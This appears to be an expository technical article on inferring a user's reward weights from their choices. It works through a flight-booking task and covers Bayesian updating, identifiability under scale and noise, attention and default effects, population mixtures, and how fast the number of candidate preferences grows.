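# Inferring user reward functions from choices: what choices identify, how fast the candidates multiply, and what a sample of simulated users covers

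## The inference problem and the flight-booking example

Reward inference is the problem of working out what a person wants from their choices. A traveller who keeps booking the cheapest flight, even when it leaves at dawn and stops twice, probably cares more about price than comfort. Economists have long used such evidence to forecast demand for new products and services. AI researchers use it to build assistants that adapt to individual users, such as a program that learns a customer's taste in flights and then books for them.

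In the basic form of the problem, a user goes through a series of rounds, each time picking one option from a small group called an option set. An assistant sees the options and the pick, but not the reasons for it. It must use a handful of these picks to predict what the user will choose when given new options.

### Reward functions and ways of choosing

Researchers describe each option by its features, which are measurable properties, such as a flight's price or duration, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A price of 0 means the cheapest flight in the range, and a price of 1 means the most expensive.

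A reward function is a rule that scores options. The usual form is a weighted sum, with one weight per feature:

r(o) = w₁φ₁(o) + w₂φ₂(o) + … + wₙφₙ(o)

Here φ₁(o) is the value of the first feature for option o, and w₁ is the weight the user places on that feature. Only the weights are hidden. A user with a negative weight on price likes cheap flights, one with a positive weight likes expensive flights, and one with a weight of zero does not care about price.

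A weighted sum cannot express every taste. It can represent a preference for early departures or for late ones, but not for midday departures over both, because the score either only rises or only falls as the departure gets later. It also cannot represent a traveller who minds a stopover only when the flight is long. But it reduces a taste to a few numbers that a program can search through.

A reward function does not settle what the user will pick until it comes with a rule for choosing. The simplest rule describes a strict maximiser, a user who always picks the option with the highest reward and breaks ties at random. A softmax chooser picks better options more often, but not always:

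P(user picks o from O) = exp(β · r(o)) / Σ exp(β · r(o′))

The sum runs over every option o′ in the option set O, and the parameter β (beta) sets how reliably the user picks the better option. If the rewards of two flights differ by 0.3, the user picks at random when β = 0, picks the better flight about 57% of the time when β = 1, and picks it about 95% of the time when β = 10. As β grows without limit, the softmax chooser approaches a strict maximiser.

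Many papers call this rule Boltzmann rationality. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, justify it by supposing that a person's choices reach a satisfactory level of reward on average, while assuming as little else as possible. The softmax formula follows, with a lower β for a person who tolerates a larger shortfall from the best option. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points to alternative models, common in marketing research, in which people maximise a reward disturbed by random noise. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) keeps the formula but questions the usual practice of holding β fixed, and lets it vary with how reliable each piece of feedback is likely to be.

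The softmax formula has a known weakness with similar options. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, gives the example of people who split evenly between a bicycle and a pony. If they can also choose a second bicycle that differs only in colour, common sense suggests that half will still take the pony, but the formula predicts that only a third will. *LESS is More* (2020) calls this the duplicates problem and addresses it in models that robots use to predict human movement. It could also matter for flights, since an airline may offer two nearly identical departures.

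If the user is a strict maximiser, an assistant can rule out a reward function for good after a single pick. Any pick by a softmax chooser might be a slip, so the assistant can only conclude from it that a reward function is less probable.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Before it sees any choice, the assistant considers a range of candidate reward functions. It gives each one a probability, and these probabilities together form the prior. When the user picks an option, the assistant works out a likelihood for each candidate: the probability that a user with those weights would have made that pick from that option set. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the probabilities after the choice:

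posterior(w) = prior(w) × likelihood(pick | w, O) / total

The total is the sum of prior times likelihood over all candidates, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) describes the process as a cycle in which each round's posterior becomes the next round's prior. If the user's weights stay the same throughout, the order of the rounds doesn't affect the result.

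A common alternative, maximum likelihood, is to look for the single reward function that makes the observed choices most probable. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes this method and notes that in general several reward functions fit equally well. It also notes that the method requires the full menu from which the user chose, an assumption that is easy to overlook. Bayes' rule requires the full menu too. A choice is evidence only in relation to the options the user turned down, so a list of past bookings without the rejected flights gives an assistant much less information than it may seem to.

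### Origins of the problem

McFadden's survey traces the mathematics of choice to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who proposed in 1927 that a person draws a scale of values at random and then picks the best option on that scale. Economists could also read this model as describing many people who each have fixed but different tastes. In 1959 Duncan Luce started instead from the axiom that the odds between two options should not change when a third becomes available. The softmax formula is a case of the rule that follows from this axiom. In 1960 Jacob Marschak and a co-author showed that every model of Luce's kind also arises from some random-utility model like Thurstone's, in which people maximise a reward with a random part. McFadden later identified the distribution of noise that this requires.

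McFadden also tested the theory by forecasting the use of BART, the San Francisco area's rail system, before it opened. The official forecast, McFadden recalls in Access Magazine, gave BART about 15% of work trips. McFadden's team surveyed individual travellers, modelled their choices and forecast 6.3%. The actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%. McFadden adds that the team was partly "right for the wrong reasons", since it had overestimated how far people would walk to a station. A model can therefore predict total choices well even when it is wrong about what people care about.

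Computer scientists came to the problem by studying machines that learn to act. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how to recover a reward function from optimal behaviour, and found that many reward functions usually explain the same behaviour. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. They had in mind tasks such as driving, where the right balance between goals is hard to write down but an expert can demonstrate it.

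*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) introduced the flight-booking version, pairing online workers in a game called FLIGHTPREF. One worker played a customer and received a reward function over eight flight features, with each weight set at random to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. The other played the assistant. Both saw three flights, and the customer described the best one in words, for example "one stop that is short". In later rounds the assistant could book at once or ask for another description. A correct booking earned 25 points, asking for another description lost 20, and a wrong booking lost 100. The game rewarded customers for describing their tastes in a way that would still help in later rounds.

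Lin and colleagues wanted to know how much more they could learn from a customer's wording than from the choice alone. A customer who asks for "the JetBlue flight" when that flight is also expensive reveals that the airline matters. From the booking alone, we couldn't tell whether the customer likes JetBlue, expensive flights, or both.

### The flight task of Qiu and colleagues

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, derived a simpler task from this game to test whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots, revise their beliefs about a user as Bayes' rule prescribes. They removed the customer's descriptions, so the assistant has only the user's picks to go on. Each user is simulated by a program that chooses according to a reward function fixed by the experimenter.

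Every flight has four features: departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The number of stops takes three values, and each of the other features takes eleven evenly spaced values between 0 and 1, which makes 3 × 11³ = 3,993 different flights. Each simulated user has one weight per feature, from the same five levels that Lin and colleagues used: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. A negative weight is a preference for low values of the feature and a positive weight for high values. The preference is strong at ±1 and weak at ±0.5. Four features with five levels each give 5⁴ = 625 combinations. Qiu and colleagues leave out the user whose weights are all zero, who would pick at random. The remaining 624 users always choose an option with the highest reward.

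An interaction lasts five rounds. In each round the assistant sees three flights and recommends one. The user then tells it whether the recommendation was correct and which flight they would pick. After each round the researchers test the assistant on 100 new sets of three flights, without telling it how it did. Random guessing would match the user about a third of the time.

For comparison, Qiu and colleagues built the Bayesian Assistant, a program that applies Bayes' rule exactly. It starts by giving all 624 candidates the same probability, and the list is short enough to update every candidate after each round. It then averages the candidates' weights, counting each candidate in proportion to its posterior probability, and recommends the flight that scores highest under this average.

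*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026), a follow-up that reuses the task, separates three parts of a recommendation: the beliefs about the user, the policy that turns those beliefs into probabilities over the three flights, and the top-ranked flight. The distinction matters even for the Bayesian Assistant. Because reward is a weighted sum, the flight that scores highest under the average weights has the highest expected reward, but it is not always the one the user is most likely to pick. Suppose that candidates holding 60% of the probability slightly favour one flight, while the remaining 40% strongly favour another. The second flight can then have the higher expected reward, even though the user is more likely to pick the first. Qiu and colleagues treat the Bayesian Assistant's performance as the upper limit for any system, but an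 assistant that always recommended the most probable pick could in principle match the user a little more often.

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that these users are simple. Real people do not always choose what suits them best, and their preferences can change over time. But the simplicity is useful because the experimenter knows each user's true weights, which nobody knows for a real traveller.

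### A worked example with two features

With only price and duration, the calculation is small enough to do by hand. The weight on price is p and the weight on duration is d. Five levels for each weight give 25 combinations, and excluding the indifferent user leaves 24 candidates, each with a prior probability of 1/24. The user is a strict maximiser and sees two flights at a time. When a candidate scores both flights equally, a user with those weights would toss a coin, so the likelihood of either pick is one half.

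In the first round, the user picks a cheap, slow flight (price 0.2, duration 0.8) over an expensive, fast one (price 0.8, duration 0.2). The first flight scores 0.2p + 0.8d and the second scores 0.8p + 0.2d, so the first scores higher by 0.6 × (d − p). The pick therefore has likelihood 1 under the ten candidates with d > p, one half under the four with d = p, and 0 under the other ten. After the update, each candidate with d > p has probability 1/12 and each with d = p has probability 1/24.

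The choice in this round is still consistent with some odd preferences. For example, a user with weights (0.5, 1), who likes expensive flights and likes long flights even more, would have made the same choice.

In the second round both flights cost the same (price 0.5), and the user picks the shorter one (duration 0.2) over the longer one (duration 0.8). Price cancels out and the difference in score is −0.6d. The likelihood is 1 if d is negative, one half if d is zero and 0 if d is positive. Qiu and colleagues make the general point that a choice between options that differ in a single feature gives direct evidence about that feature, and here it removes everyone who likes long flights. Five candidates remain:

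| Price weight, duration weight | Likelihood of first pick | Likelihood of second pick | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −0.5) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| (−1, −1) | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| (−0.5, −0.5) | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| (−1, 0) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| (−0.5, 0) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/6 |

The products add up to 3, and dividing each by 3 gives the posterior. The candidate (−1, −0.5) has the highest individual probability, but the five candidates express only three distinct preferences, each with a probability of 1/3. The weights (−1, −1) and (−0.5, −0.5) both describe a user who cares equally about price and duration. No choice by a strict maximiser can tell them apart, because doubling every weight leaves the ranking of flights unchanged. The weights (−1, 0) and (−0.5, 0) both describe a user who cares only about price, while (−1, −0.5) describes one who cares about price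 twice as much as duration. After two picks, the assistant can therefore infer that the user likes cheap flights, but not how much the user values speed.

The treatment of ties affects these numbers. Qiu and colleagues write the likelihood in their task as a consistency check, which is 1 if the pick has the highest score under a candidate and 0 if it does not. Under that rule, all five candidates would end with a probability of 1/5, and the three preferences would have probabilities of 2/5 for equal concern, 2/5 for price alone and 1/5 for the mixture, instead of being equally probable. Counting a tie between two flights as one half is more accurate, because the simulated users break ties at random. The recommendations in this example would not change, because the average weight on price is twice the average weight on duration under either rule.

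The assumption that the user always picks the flight with the highest reward has a larger effect. Under this assumption, the first pick rules out the candidate (−0.5, −1), which weights duration more than price, because a user with those weights would have taken the faster flight. A softmax chooser with the same weights and β = 10 would take the slower flight about 5% of the time. If the assistant allows for that, the candidate remains possible, but (−1, −0.5) is about 19 times as likely after both rounds.

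### What a wrong inference costs

Suppose the next option set contains one flight with price 0.3 and duration 0.6 and another with price 0.5 and duration 0.3. A user who cares only about price takes the first. So does a user who cares twice as much about price as about duration, though by a narrow margin. A user who cares equally about both takes the second. An assistant that relies on its posterior will recommend the first flight, with a one-in-three chance of having misjudged the user.

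This mistake is small if the assistant only recommends flights, because the user can pick the other one. It is more serious if the assistant books flights by itself. The instructions for the game of Lin and colleagues describe a customer who hopes the assistant will eventually book the right flights without help. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) formalizes the general case, in which a person and a robot both earn reward according to the person's reward function, but the robot does not know that function at first. A robot that settles on the wrong function can pursue the wrong goal very skillfully. The booking assistant would keep buying cheap, slow tickets for someone who would have paid more to arrive sooner, and if it no longer shows that person the alternatives, it will not see the choices that could correct it.

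## What unlimited choices can and cannot reveal

The two-feature example left candidates that no further choices could separate, such as (−1, −1) and (−0.5, −0.5). A reward function is identifiable if unlimited choice data would recover it, given the assumed way of choosing. Two reward functions are choice-equivalent if they lead to the same choices from every option set or, for a softmax chooser, the same choice probabilities.

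*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) uses a weaker standard. It calls a model of preferences identifiable if unlimited data lead to a reward function with the same optimal behaviour as the true one. This is enough for an assistant that only has to act well.

Assuming unlimited data can also make a method look better than it is. *Preference Identification* (2018) argues that when a person's preference may take almost any form, a large but finite set of comparisons generally does not identify it even approximately, although an infinite set would reveal it exactly. The flight task avoids this problem because its 3,993 flights form a finite number of option sets, and an assistant could in principle show the user all of them.

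### Scale and noise

Multiplying the weights by any positive number c, like doubling them, leaves a strict maximiser's choices unchanged. The difference between two scores becomes c times as large but keeps its sign, and the choices depend only on the sign. Unlimited choices can therefore reveal the ratios between the weights but not their overall size, so the 624 candidates in the flight task fall into a smaller number of distinguishable groups.

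Unlimited choices do reveal a change in the ratios between weights. For example, suppose one flight has price 0.2 and duration 0.8, and another has price 0.7 and duration 0.2. A user with weights (−1, −0.5) on price and duration scores them −0.6 and −0.8 and picks the cheaper flight. A user with weights (−1, −1) scores them −1.0 and −0.9 and picks the faster one.

The missing scale can still affect a recommendation. The Bayesian Assistant averages the weights of its candidates, so a candidate with larger weights affects the average more. Suppose the assistant assigns equal probability to the user caring only about price, with weights (−1, 0), and only about duration, with weights (0, −1). The average is (−0.5, −0.5). If one flight is cheaper by 0.3 and the other is faster by 0.4, the assistant recommends the faster one. If (0, −1) is replaced with its choice-equivalent (0, −0.5), the average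 becomes (−0.5, −0.25), and the assistant recommends the cheaper flight. A strict maximiser would make the same choices under either version, so the recommendation depends on the prior. Qiu and colleagues give both versions the same prior probability for every feature, which at least treats the features evenly.

A softmax chooser provides more information, because the frequency of each pick depends on the size of the difference in reward. Dividing the probabilities of two options and taking the logarithm gives their log odds:

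ln [P(o) / P(o′)] = β · (r(o) − r(o′)) = Σ βwₖ · (φₖ(o) − φₖ(o′))

Here k runs over the features. The parameter β and the weights appear only as a product, so doubling β and halving every weight leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. For example, a user with weights (−1, −1) and β = 4 is choice-equivalent to a user with weights (−0.5, −0.5) and β = 8.

If the assistant knows that β is 4 for both users, it can tell them apart. When two flights cost the same and differ by 0.6 in duration, the user with weights (−1, −1) has log odds of 4 × 1 × 0.6 = 2.4 of picking the shorter one, and picks it about 92% of the time. The user with weights (−0.5, −0.5) has log odds of 1.2 and picks it about 77% of the time. Without knowing β, the assistant cannot tell whether someone who picks the shorter flight 77% of the time gives duration little weight or chooses more randomly.

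Mistakes make a user's reward function easier to infer. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern in comparisons between whole courses of action. Error-free comparisons reveal only which option is better, but softmax comparisons, in which the user sometimes picks the worse option, also reveal how much better it is. They warn that this advantage relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on seeing each comparison many times.

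Researchers who do not know β often set it to 1 and estimate the product of β and the weights. This product is enough to predict one user's choices, and the ratios between the weights still show how much extra the user would pay for a faster flight. Researchers cannot use it to compare how strongly two users feel, because their values of β may differ.

Questions about single options can recover the scale of the rewards. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies a model in which each option's reward has a mean and a normally distributed error. Multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number leaves every comparison probability unchanged, and so does adding a constant to every mean. Asking how likely one option's reward is to exceed each of two fixed thresholds resolves both ambiguities. For a flight, the questions might be whether the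 user would book it at all and whether they would be delighted with it. If the answers place the mean two standard deviations above a threshold of 0 and one standard deviation above a threshold of 1, the standard deviation must be 1 and the mean 2.

### Option sets that vary enough

Knowing β does not help if the options never vary in the right way. Suppose that whenever one flight has more stops than another, it also takes longer by the same amount on the 0-to-1 scale. Call this shared difference x. The difference in score is then:

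w_stops · x + w_duration · x = (w_stops + w_duration) · x

Only the sum of the two weights affects the choice, so a user who minds only stops, with weights (−1, 0), can't be distinguished from one who minds only the flight's duration, with weights (0, −1).

Let d be the list of feature differences between two options that the user sees together. If some list of numbers v, not all zero, gives v₁d₁ + v₂d₂ + … + vₙdₙ = 0 for every such pair, then adding v to the weights changes no difference in score and therefore no choice. In general, the weights of a softmax chooser with a known β are identifiable exactly when no such v exists, which means that the differences span the whole feature space. With four features, this requires four differences, none of them a linear combination of the others.

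*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) describes this as the usual condition for a reward that is a weighted sum. For users who pursue several objectives at once, it uses a stronger condition that requires at least k(k+1)/2 distinct differences for k features, so four features would need at least ten.

The assistant needs more than four differences to learn the ratios between a strict maximiser's weights. Four pairs of flights that each differ in one feature satisfy the spanning condition, and would be enough to work out all four weights of a softmax chooser from how often they pick each flight, but would reveal only the signs of a strict maximiser's weights. To learn the ratios, the assistant has to offer trade-offs at different rates, such as a small saving for a long delay and a large saving for a short one.

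*ResponseRank* (2025) notes that when researchers estimate a separate reward for each item instead of weights on features, they can compare rewards only between items linked by a chain of comparisons. If people compare poems only with poems, their choices don't show how much they like a poem relative to something else. Features help because a price weight learned from short flights also applies to long ones. But if the flights in each option set all have the same number of stops, the weight on stops remains unknown.

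An experimenter can build option sets that satisfy these conditions, and the flight grid contains every combination of feature values. Booking records may not satisfy them, because real stopovers add time. An assistant trained on such records might do well until it has to choose between a long non-stop flight and a short flight with a connection.

### Comparisons and demonstrations

That example illustrates a general point by Skalse and colleagues. Ambiguity about the reward function causes harm only when the functions that fit the data disagree about something the assistant has to do. Weights of (−1, −1) and (−0.5, −0.5) on stops and duration always lead to the same flight recommendation, while (−1, 0) and (0, −1) are only sure to agree when stops and duration rise together.

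Skalse and colleagues work this out for multi-step tasks, in which a person moves from state to state and collects a reward at each step. The data can be demonstrations, which show how the person acts, or comparisons between trajectories (sequences of steps). They assume unlimited data, a known task and, where there is noise, a known β.

| Data | What remains undetermined about the reward |
|---|---|
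| Demonstrations of every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Demonstrations by a softmax chooser | Potential shaping, and how an action's expected reward divides among its possible outcomes |
| Softmax comparisons of partial trajectories | Only the rewards of impossible steps |
| Softmax comparisons of complete trajectories | Potential shaping with the same potential at every starting point, and the rewards of unreachable steps |
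| Error-free comparisons of partial trajectories | At least the scale and the rewards of impossible steps; in some tasks, any change that preserves the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero |

Potential shaping assigns each state s a potential Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. The discount factor γ sets how much a later reward counts relative to an immediate one. For example, with γ = 1, a traveller might gain 5 extra points on arriving in Frankfurt and lose 5 on leaving. Every complete trip through Frankfurt has the same total as before, so the traveller's best route is the same and demonstrations cannot reveal the extra points. Comparing partial trips can reveal them, because a trip that stops in Frankfurt keeps the 5 points. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that, without further structure, richer demonstration data do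 not remove this ambiguity.

Most of these ambiguities are harmless if the goal is only to find the best behaviour in the same task, but they can matter in a different one. Skalse and colleagues prove that if actions have different consequences in the new task, a reward function that fits the old data perfectly can take almost any values where the consequences changed. The proof assumes that rewards depend on where an action leads as well as on the action itself.

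Even within one task, error-free comparisons of outcomes may not identify the better action if outcomes depend on chance. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a safe action yields 0, and a risky action yields a loss of 10 or a win, each with probability one half. If the win is worth 11, the risky action has an expected reward of 0.5 and is better than the safe one. If the win is worth 9, its expected reward is −0.5 and the safe action is better. In both cases, a person who compares outcomes without error prefers the win to the safe result and the safe result to the loss, so these preferences cannot show whether the risk is worth taking.

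The example assumes that people compare segments of behaviour by their partial return, the sum of the rewards within each segment. Knox and colleagues show that, under this assumption, comparisons can also fail to identify the best behaviour when outcomes involve no chance. Suppose a person can leave a building by taking one big step that loses 10 points, or two small steps that each lose the same, smaller number of points. Error-free comparisons of single steps show only that a small step is better than the big one. The two-step route is better if each small step loses 4 points, and worse if each loses 6.

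Noise in the choices does not reveal whether a constant has been added to the reward for every step, because the constant raises the partial returns of two equally long segments by the same amount and so changes no preference. Yet the constant can completely change the best behaviour when the task may end early. For example, changing the reward for each step from −1 to +1 can change the best plan from reaching the goal quickly to never reaching it. Noise also does not reveal the discount factor when the choices compare single steps, because those comparisons do not involve later rewards.

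Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a segment by its regret, or how far its decisions fall short of the best available ones. They prove that preferences based on regret identify a reward function with the same optimal behaviour as the true one, with or without noise. In their tests with human participants, regret predicted preferences better than partial return did. But the model assumes that people can recognise an optimal decision.

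These problems mostly disappear for a single flight booking, because the decision ends there and the two models coincide. However, adding the same constant to every flight's score changes none of the user's picks, so the picks cannot show whether the user would rather stay at home unless one of the options is to book nothing.

### When the way of choosing is unknown

So far the assistant has known how users turn rewards into choices. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, drops part of this assumption. In this model, the log odds of picking one option over another are:

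log odds = default + attention × difference in reward

The default covers any tendency unrelated to reward, such as picking the first option listed. Attention plays the role of β, but it can differ between comparisons. It is low when the important difference is hard to notice, for example when a baggage fee appears only in the small print.

Xing proves that comparison data alone cannot separate rewards, attention and defaults. For any rewards and any non-negative levels of attention, the defaults can be set to make up the rest of the observed log odds, which fits the data exactly. Suppose a user picks a cheap flight over a fast one 70% of the time, which gives log odds of about 0.85. The cheap flight might be better by 0.85, with attention at 1 and no default. It might be better by 8.5, with attention at 0.1 and no default. Or it might be worse by 1, with attention at 1 and a default of 1.85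 because it came first in the list. More choices between the same flights would only make the estimate of 70% more precise.

Ruling out defaults helps identify the order of the rewards but not their size. Any rewards that agree with the majority in every pair can then fit the data, given suitable levels of attention. Even so, an assistant that wrongly assumes constant attention can get the order wrong. In an example from Xing, A is better than B and B is better than C. People pick A over B about 60% of the time, A over C about 60% and B over C about 88%. Under constant attention, the log odds for A over C should equal the sum of the other two, which would make A's lead over C the largest of the three. The standard model cannot match all three rates, and it ranks B above A although most people choosing between the two pick A.

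Such contradictions can serve as a warning. Xing found more of them than chance would produce in votes between chatbots on Chatbot Arena. About 4.2% of the variation in the log odds was inconsistent with any single set of rewards, compared with the 2.5% expected from sampling noise. Differences in attention could explain the excess, but so could combining votes from people who want different things.

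Economists respond by modelling where attention and defaults come from. In *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models*, Kristensen and Zhu (2026) assume that people start with beliefs about the options and decide how much costly information to gather. A person's default then follows from those beliefs and the cost of information, so the researcher can't assign whatever default fits the choices. They also assume that observed and unobserved influences add together, and that some observed variables affect one part of the model but not the others. With enough variation in these variables, the observed parts of the payoffs and information cost are identifiable, even if the researcher does not know what people believed beforehand. They conclude that an observer can learn very little without such restrictions.

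*Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics* (2025) lists a similar requirement: something must change how much exposure an option gets without changing its value, or the reverse. The order of flights on a screen could do this. Suppose a user picks the cheap flight 75% of the time when it is at the top and 55% when it is at the bottom. The log odds are about 1.1 and 0.2. If the top position adds as much to the log odds as the bottom position subtracts, the average of 0.65 is due to reward, and the 0.45 difference from that average is due to the default. This answers the objection about defaults, but it does not separate attention from the difference in reward, since 0.65 is still the product of the two.

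For that, the assistant needs evidence other than choices. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The true difference was known, and the choices carried information about its direction but almost none about its size. Response times carried some information about size, since people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. This is only indirect evidence for flights, because the judgements were of fact, not taste, and a slow answer can have many causes. The customers' descriptions in Lin and colleagues' game may be more useful, since a customer who asks for a short stopover has clearly noticed the stopovers.

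Xing's model still assumes that attention is never negative, so looking harder never makes people favour the worse option. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption too. They define a planner as whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including biases and mistakes. They show that any reward function fits any behaviour under some planner.

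A traveller who always books the cheapest flight may like cheap flights and choose well, like expensive flights and always choose the worst option, or want nothing and book cheap flights out of habit. Observing more situations would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer can predict the person's behaviour perfectly, and all three explanations would still fit.

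Scientists often deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function together. They prove that a sensible explanation and its opposite are about equally simple in any reasonable programming language, because turning one into the other takes only two minus signs, one for the reward and one for the planner. The explanation by habit is among the simplest. They also conjecture, with informal arguments, that a realistic account would be longer, because it has to specify how strong each human bias is and when it applies.

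They answer that observers need normative assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People often agree when they judge each other's wishes, so they must share some assumptions of this kind. The softmax formula with a positive β is one such assumption. It rules out the traveller who always picks the worst option. It also rules out the creature of habit, because a softmax chooser who wants nothing would pick at random. The argument shows that part of the answer always comes from the observer, not that reward inference is hopeless.

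The assumed model of how people choose can be wrong, and real people are less consistent than any simple formula. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) distinguishes this problem, called misspecification, from ambiguity. Under ambiguity, the assistant can detect that several reward functions fit, whereas misspecification may leave it confident in a single wrong answer even with unlimited data. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and co-authors in which inaccurate models of human behaviour caused large errors in the inferred reward, though better models reduced the errors. They doubt that any model will ever be free of such inaccuracies.

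### Populations that give one or two choices each

Many data sets contain a great number of people and only one or two choices from each. No individual's weights are identifiable from so little, but the mix of weights in the population may be. It would be useful to an assistant as a prior for its next user. If all users are softmax choosers, the share of people who pick option o is:

share(o | O) = Σ (fraction of people with weights w) × P(o | O, w)

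The sum is over all the weights in the population, and it becomes an integral if the weights vary continuously. Economists call this a mixed logit or random-coefficients logit model.

If people choose from varied option sets, the mix of reward functions in the population can be inferred from the share who pick each option. Suppose β is 4, half the population does not care about duration, and the other half has a weight of −1 on it. Between two flights that differ only in duration, by 0.6, 50% of the first half and 92% of the second pick the shorter flight, or 71% overall. A uniform population with a weight of about −0.37 would produce the same share. But when the durations differ by 1.0, 74% of the divided population and 81% of the uniform population pick the shorter flight. Asking each person once is therefore enough to tell these two populations apart, if different people see different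 pairs.

*Semiparametric Identification and Fisher Information* (2016) reports that Fox, Kim, Ryan and Bajari proved in 2012 that the distribution of tastes in a mixed logit model is identifiable without any assumption about its shape. It adds that identification is irregular for quantities such as the fraction of people whose weight lies below a given value, which means that estimates of them improve more slowly with more data than ordinary averages do. *Identification of Random Coefficient Latent Utility Models* (2020) covers a wider class of models and shows that the moments of the distribution, such as its mean and variance, are identifiable. If those moments determine the distribution, the whole distribution is also identifiable.

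Noise and scale are also confounded in populations. The shares identify only the distribution of β times the weights, so a population in which some people care less about everything produces the same shares as one in which some people choose more carelessly.

These results also depend on features and a noise formula to connect one option set to the next. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) examines what can be identified without them when each person anonymously answers one question with two options. Only the average preference can be. If half the people pick each flight, they may be split into two equal camps with firm preferences, they may all be choosing erratically, or they may have no preference and have picked only because the form required it. An assistant would need to learn individual tastes in the first case and average out the noise in the second, and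 it could offer either flight in the third.

Asking the same person the same question twice helps separate lasting disagreement from noise. Saravanan and colleagues compare how often two different people disagree with how often one person gives two different answers. With two firm camps of equal size, two random people disagree half the time and nobody contradicts themselves. If everyone chooses at random, both rates are one half. If people in the two camps pick their own favourite only 77% of the time, two random people still disagree half the time, but each person contradicts themselves about 35% of the time. The gap of 15 percentage points measures how much of the disagreement lasts. The calculation assumes that a person's two answers are independent given their taste, which would be false if people remembered and repeated their first answer. Letting people decline to choose reveals ties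 that forced choices hide.

Showing three options at a time can also help. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes work by Chidambaram and co-authors, who argue that choices between two options can be insufficient when groups differ in unobserved ways. They therefore favour richer feedback, such as rankings of three options. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) studies populations in which people who like one option tend to like certain others. No number of choices between two options can identify these correlations, but picks of the best of three can. The flight task already uses sets of three.

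When people cannot rank some options and take whichever stands out, what their choices reveal also depends on how the options are presented. In one such case, *Identifying Behavioral Types* (2026) finds that the types are identifiable only if some situation makes the worst option stand out most, the next worst second, and so on up to the best. A booking site that always lists the most attractive flights first would never create such a situation.

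An assistant that serves a whole group, such as one that picks a single flight for a touring party, may want to know the group's average reward. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that anonymous choices cannot reveal this average in general. Suppose β is 1, half the group prefers the cheap flight by 4, and the other half prefers the fast one by 1. Members of this group would pick the cheap flight about 63% of the time. If everyone instead preferred the cheap flight by 0.5, they would pick it 62% of the time. The cheap flight's average advantage is 1.5 in the divided group but only 0.5 in the other. The mixed logit model can recover the average because it also assumes that the same few features explain everyone's choices and that everyone's errors follow the same formula.

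## Counting the candidates and the choices needed to separate them

The Bayesian Assistant can keep a separate probability for every candidate because the flight task has only 624 of them. That number depends on how many features the experimenter includes and how many levels each weight can take. With d features and L levels per weight, there are L^d combinations, or L^d − 1 candidates after leaving out the indifferent user. At five levels per weight, each additional feature multiplies the number of combinations by five.

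Some candidates express the same preference, because doubling every weight leaves a strict maximiser's choices unchanged. On the five-level scale, a candidate has a double only if all its weights are −0.5, 0 or 0.5. There are 3^d − 1 such candidates, and each has exactly one double, with weights of −1, 0 or 1. Multiplying by any other positive number takes at least one weight off the scale. Counting each pair once gives the number of distinct preferences:

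(5^d − 1) − (3^d − 1) = 5^d − 3^d

| Features | Candidates | Distinct preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 16 |
| 3 | 124 | 98 |
| 4 | 624 | 544 |
| 5 | 3,124 | 2,882 |
| 6 | 15,624 | 14,896 |
| 7 | 78,124 | 75,938 |
| 8 | 390,624 | 384,064 |

Removing the duplicates shortens the list by 13% for four features and by less than 2% for eight, so the number of candidates still grows exponentially. But the duplicates affect the prior, because if all 624 candidates for four features are equally probable, 80 of the 544 distinct preferences start with twice the probability of the others. These 80 preferences belong to users who care equally about every feature that matters to them.

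### How the count depends on the representation

A coarser description of taste needs fewer candidates. If the assistant only has to identify which of d features matter, there are 2^d possibilities, or 256 for eight features. If it also has to infer whether the user likes high or low values of each feature that matters, there are 3^d, or 6,561.

Including interactions between features produces far more candidates. For example, the experimenter can add a weight on the product of stops and duration to represent a traveller who minds a stopover only when the flight is long. Eight features form 28 pairs, so adding a weight for every pair brings the total to 36 weights. If each weight has five possible levels, there are about 1.5 × 10²⁵ candidates. Even four features would have ten weights and almost ten million candidates.

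Without any features, a preference could be any ranking of the options, and n options have n! rankings. Ten flights have 3,628,800 rankings. For the 3,993 flights in the task, the number has more than 12,600 digits.

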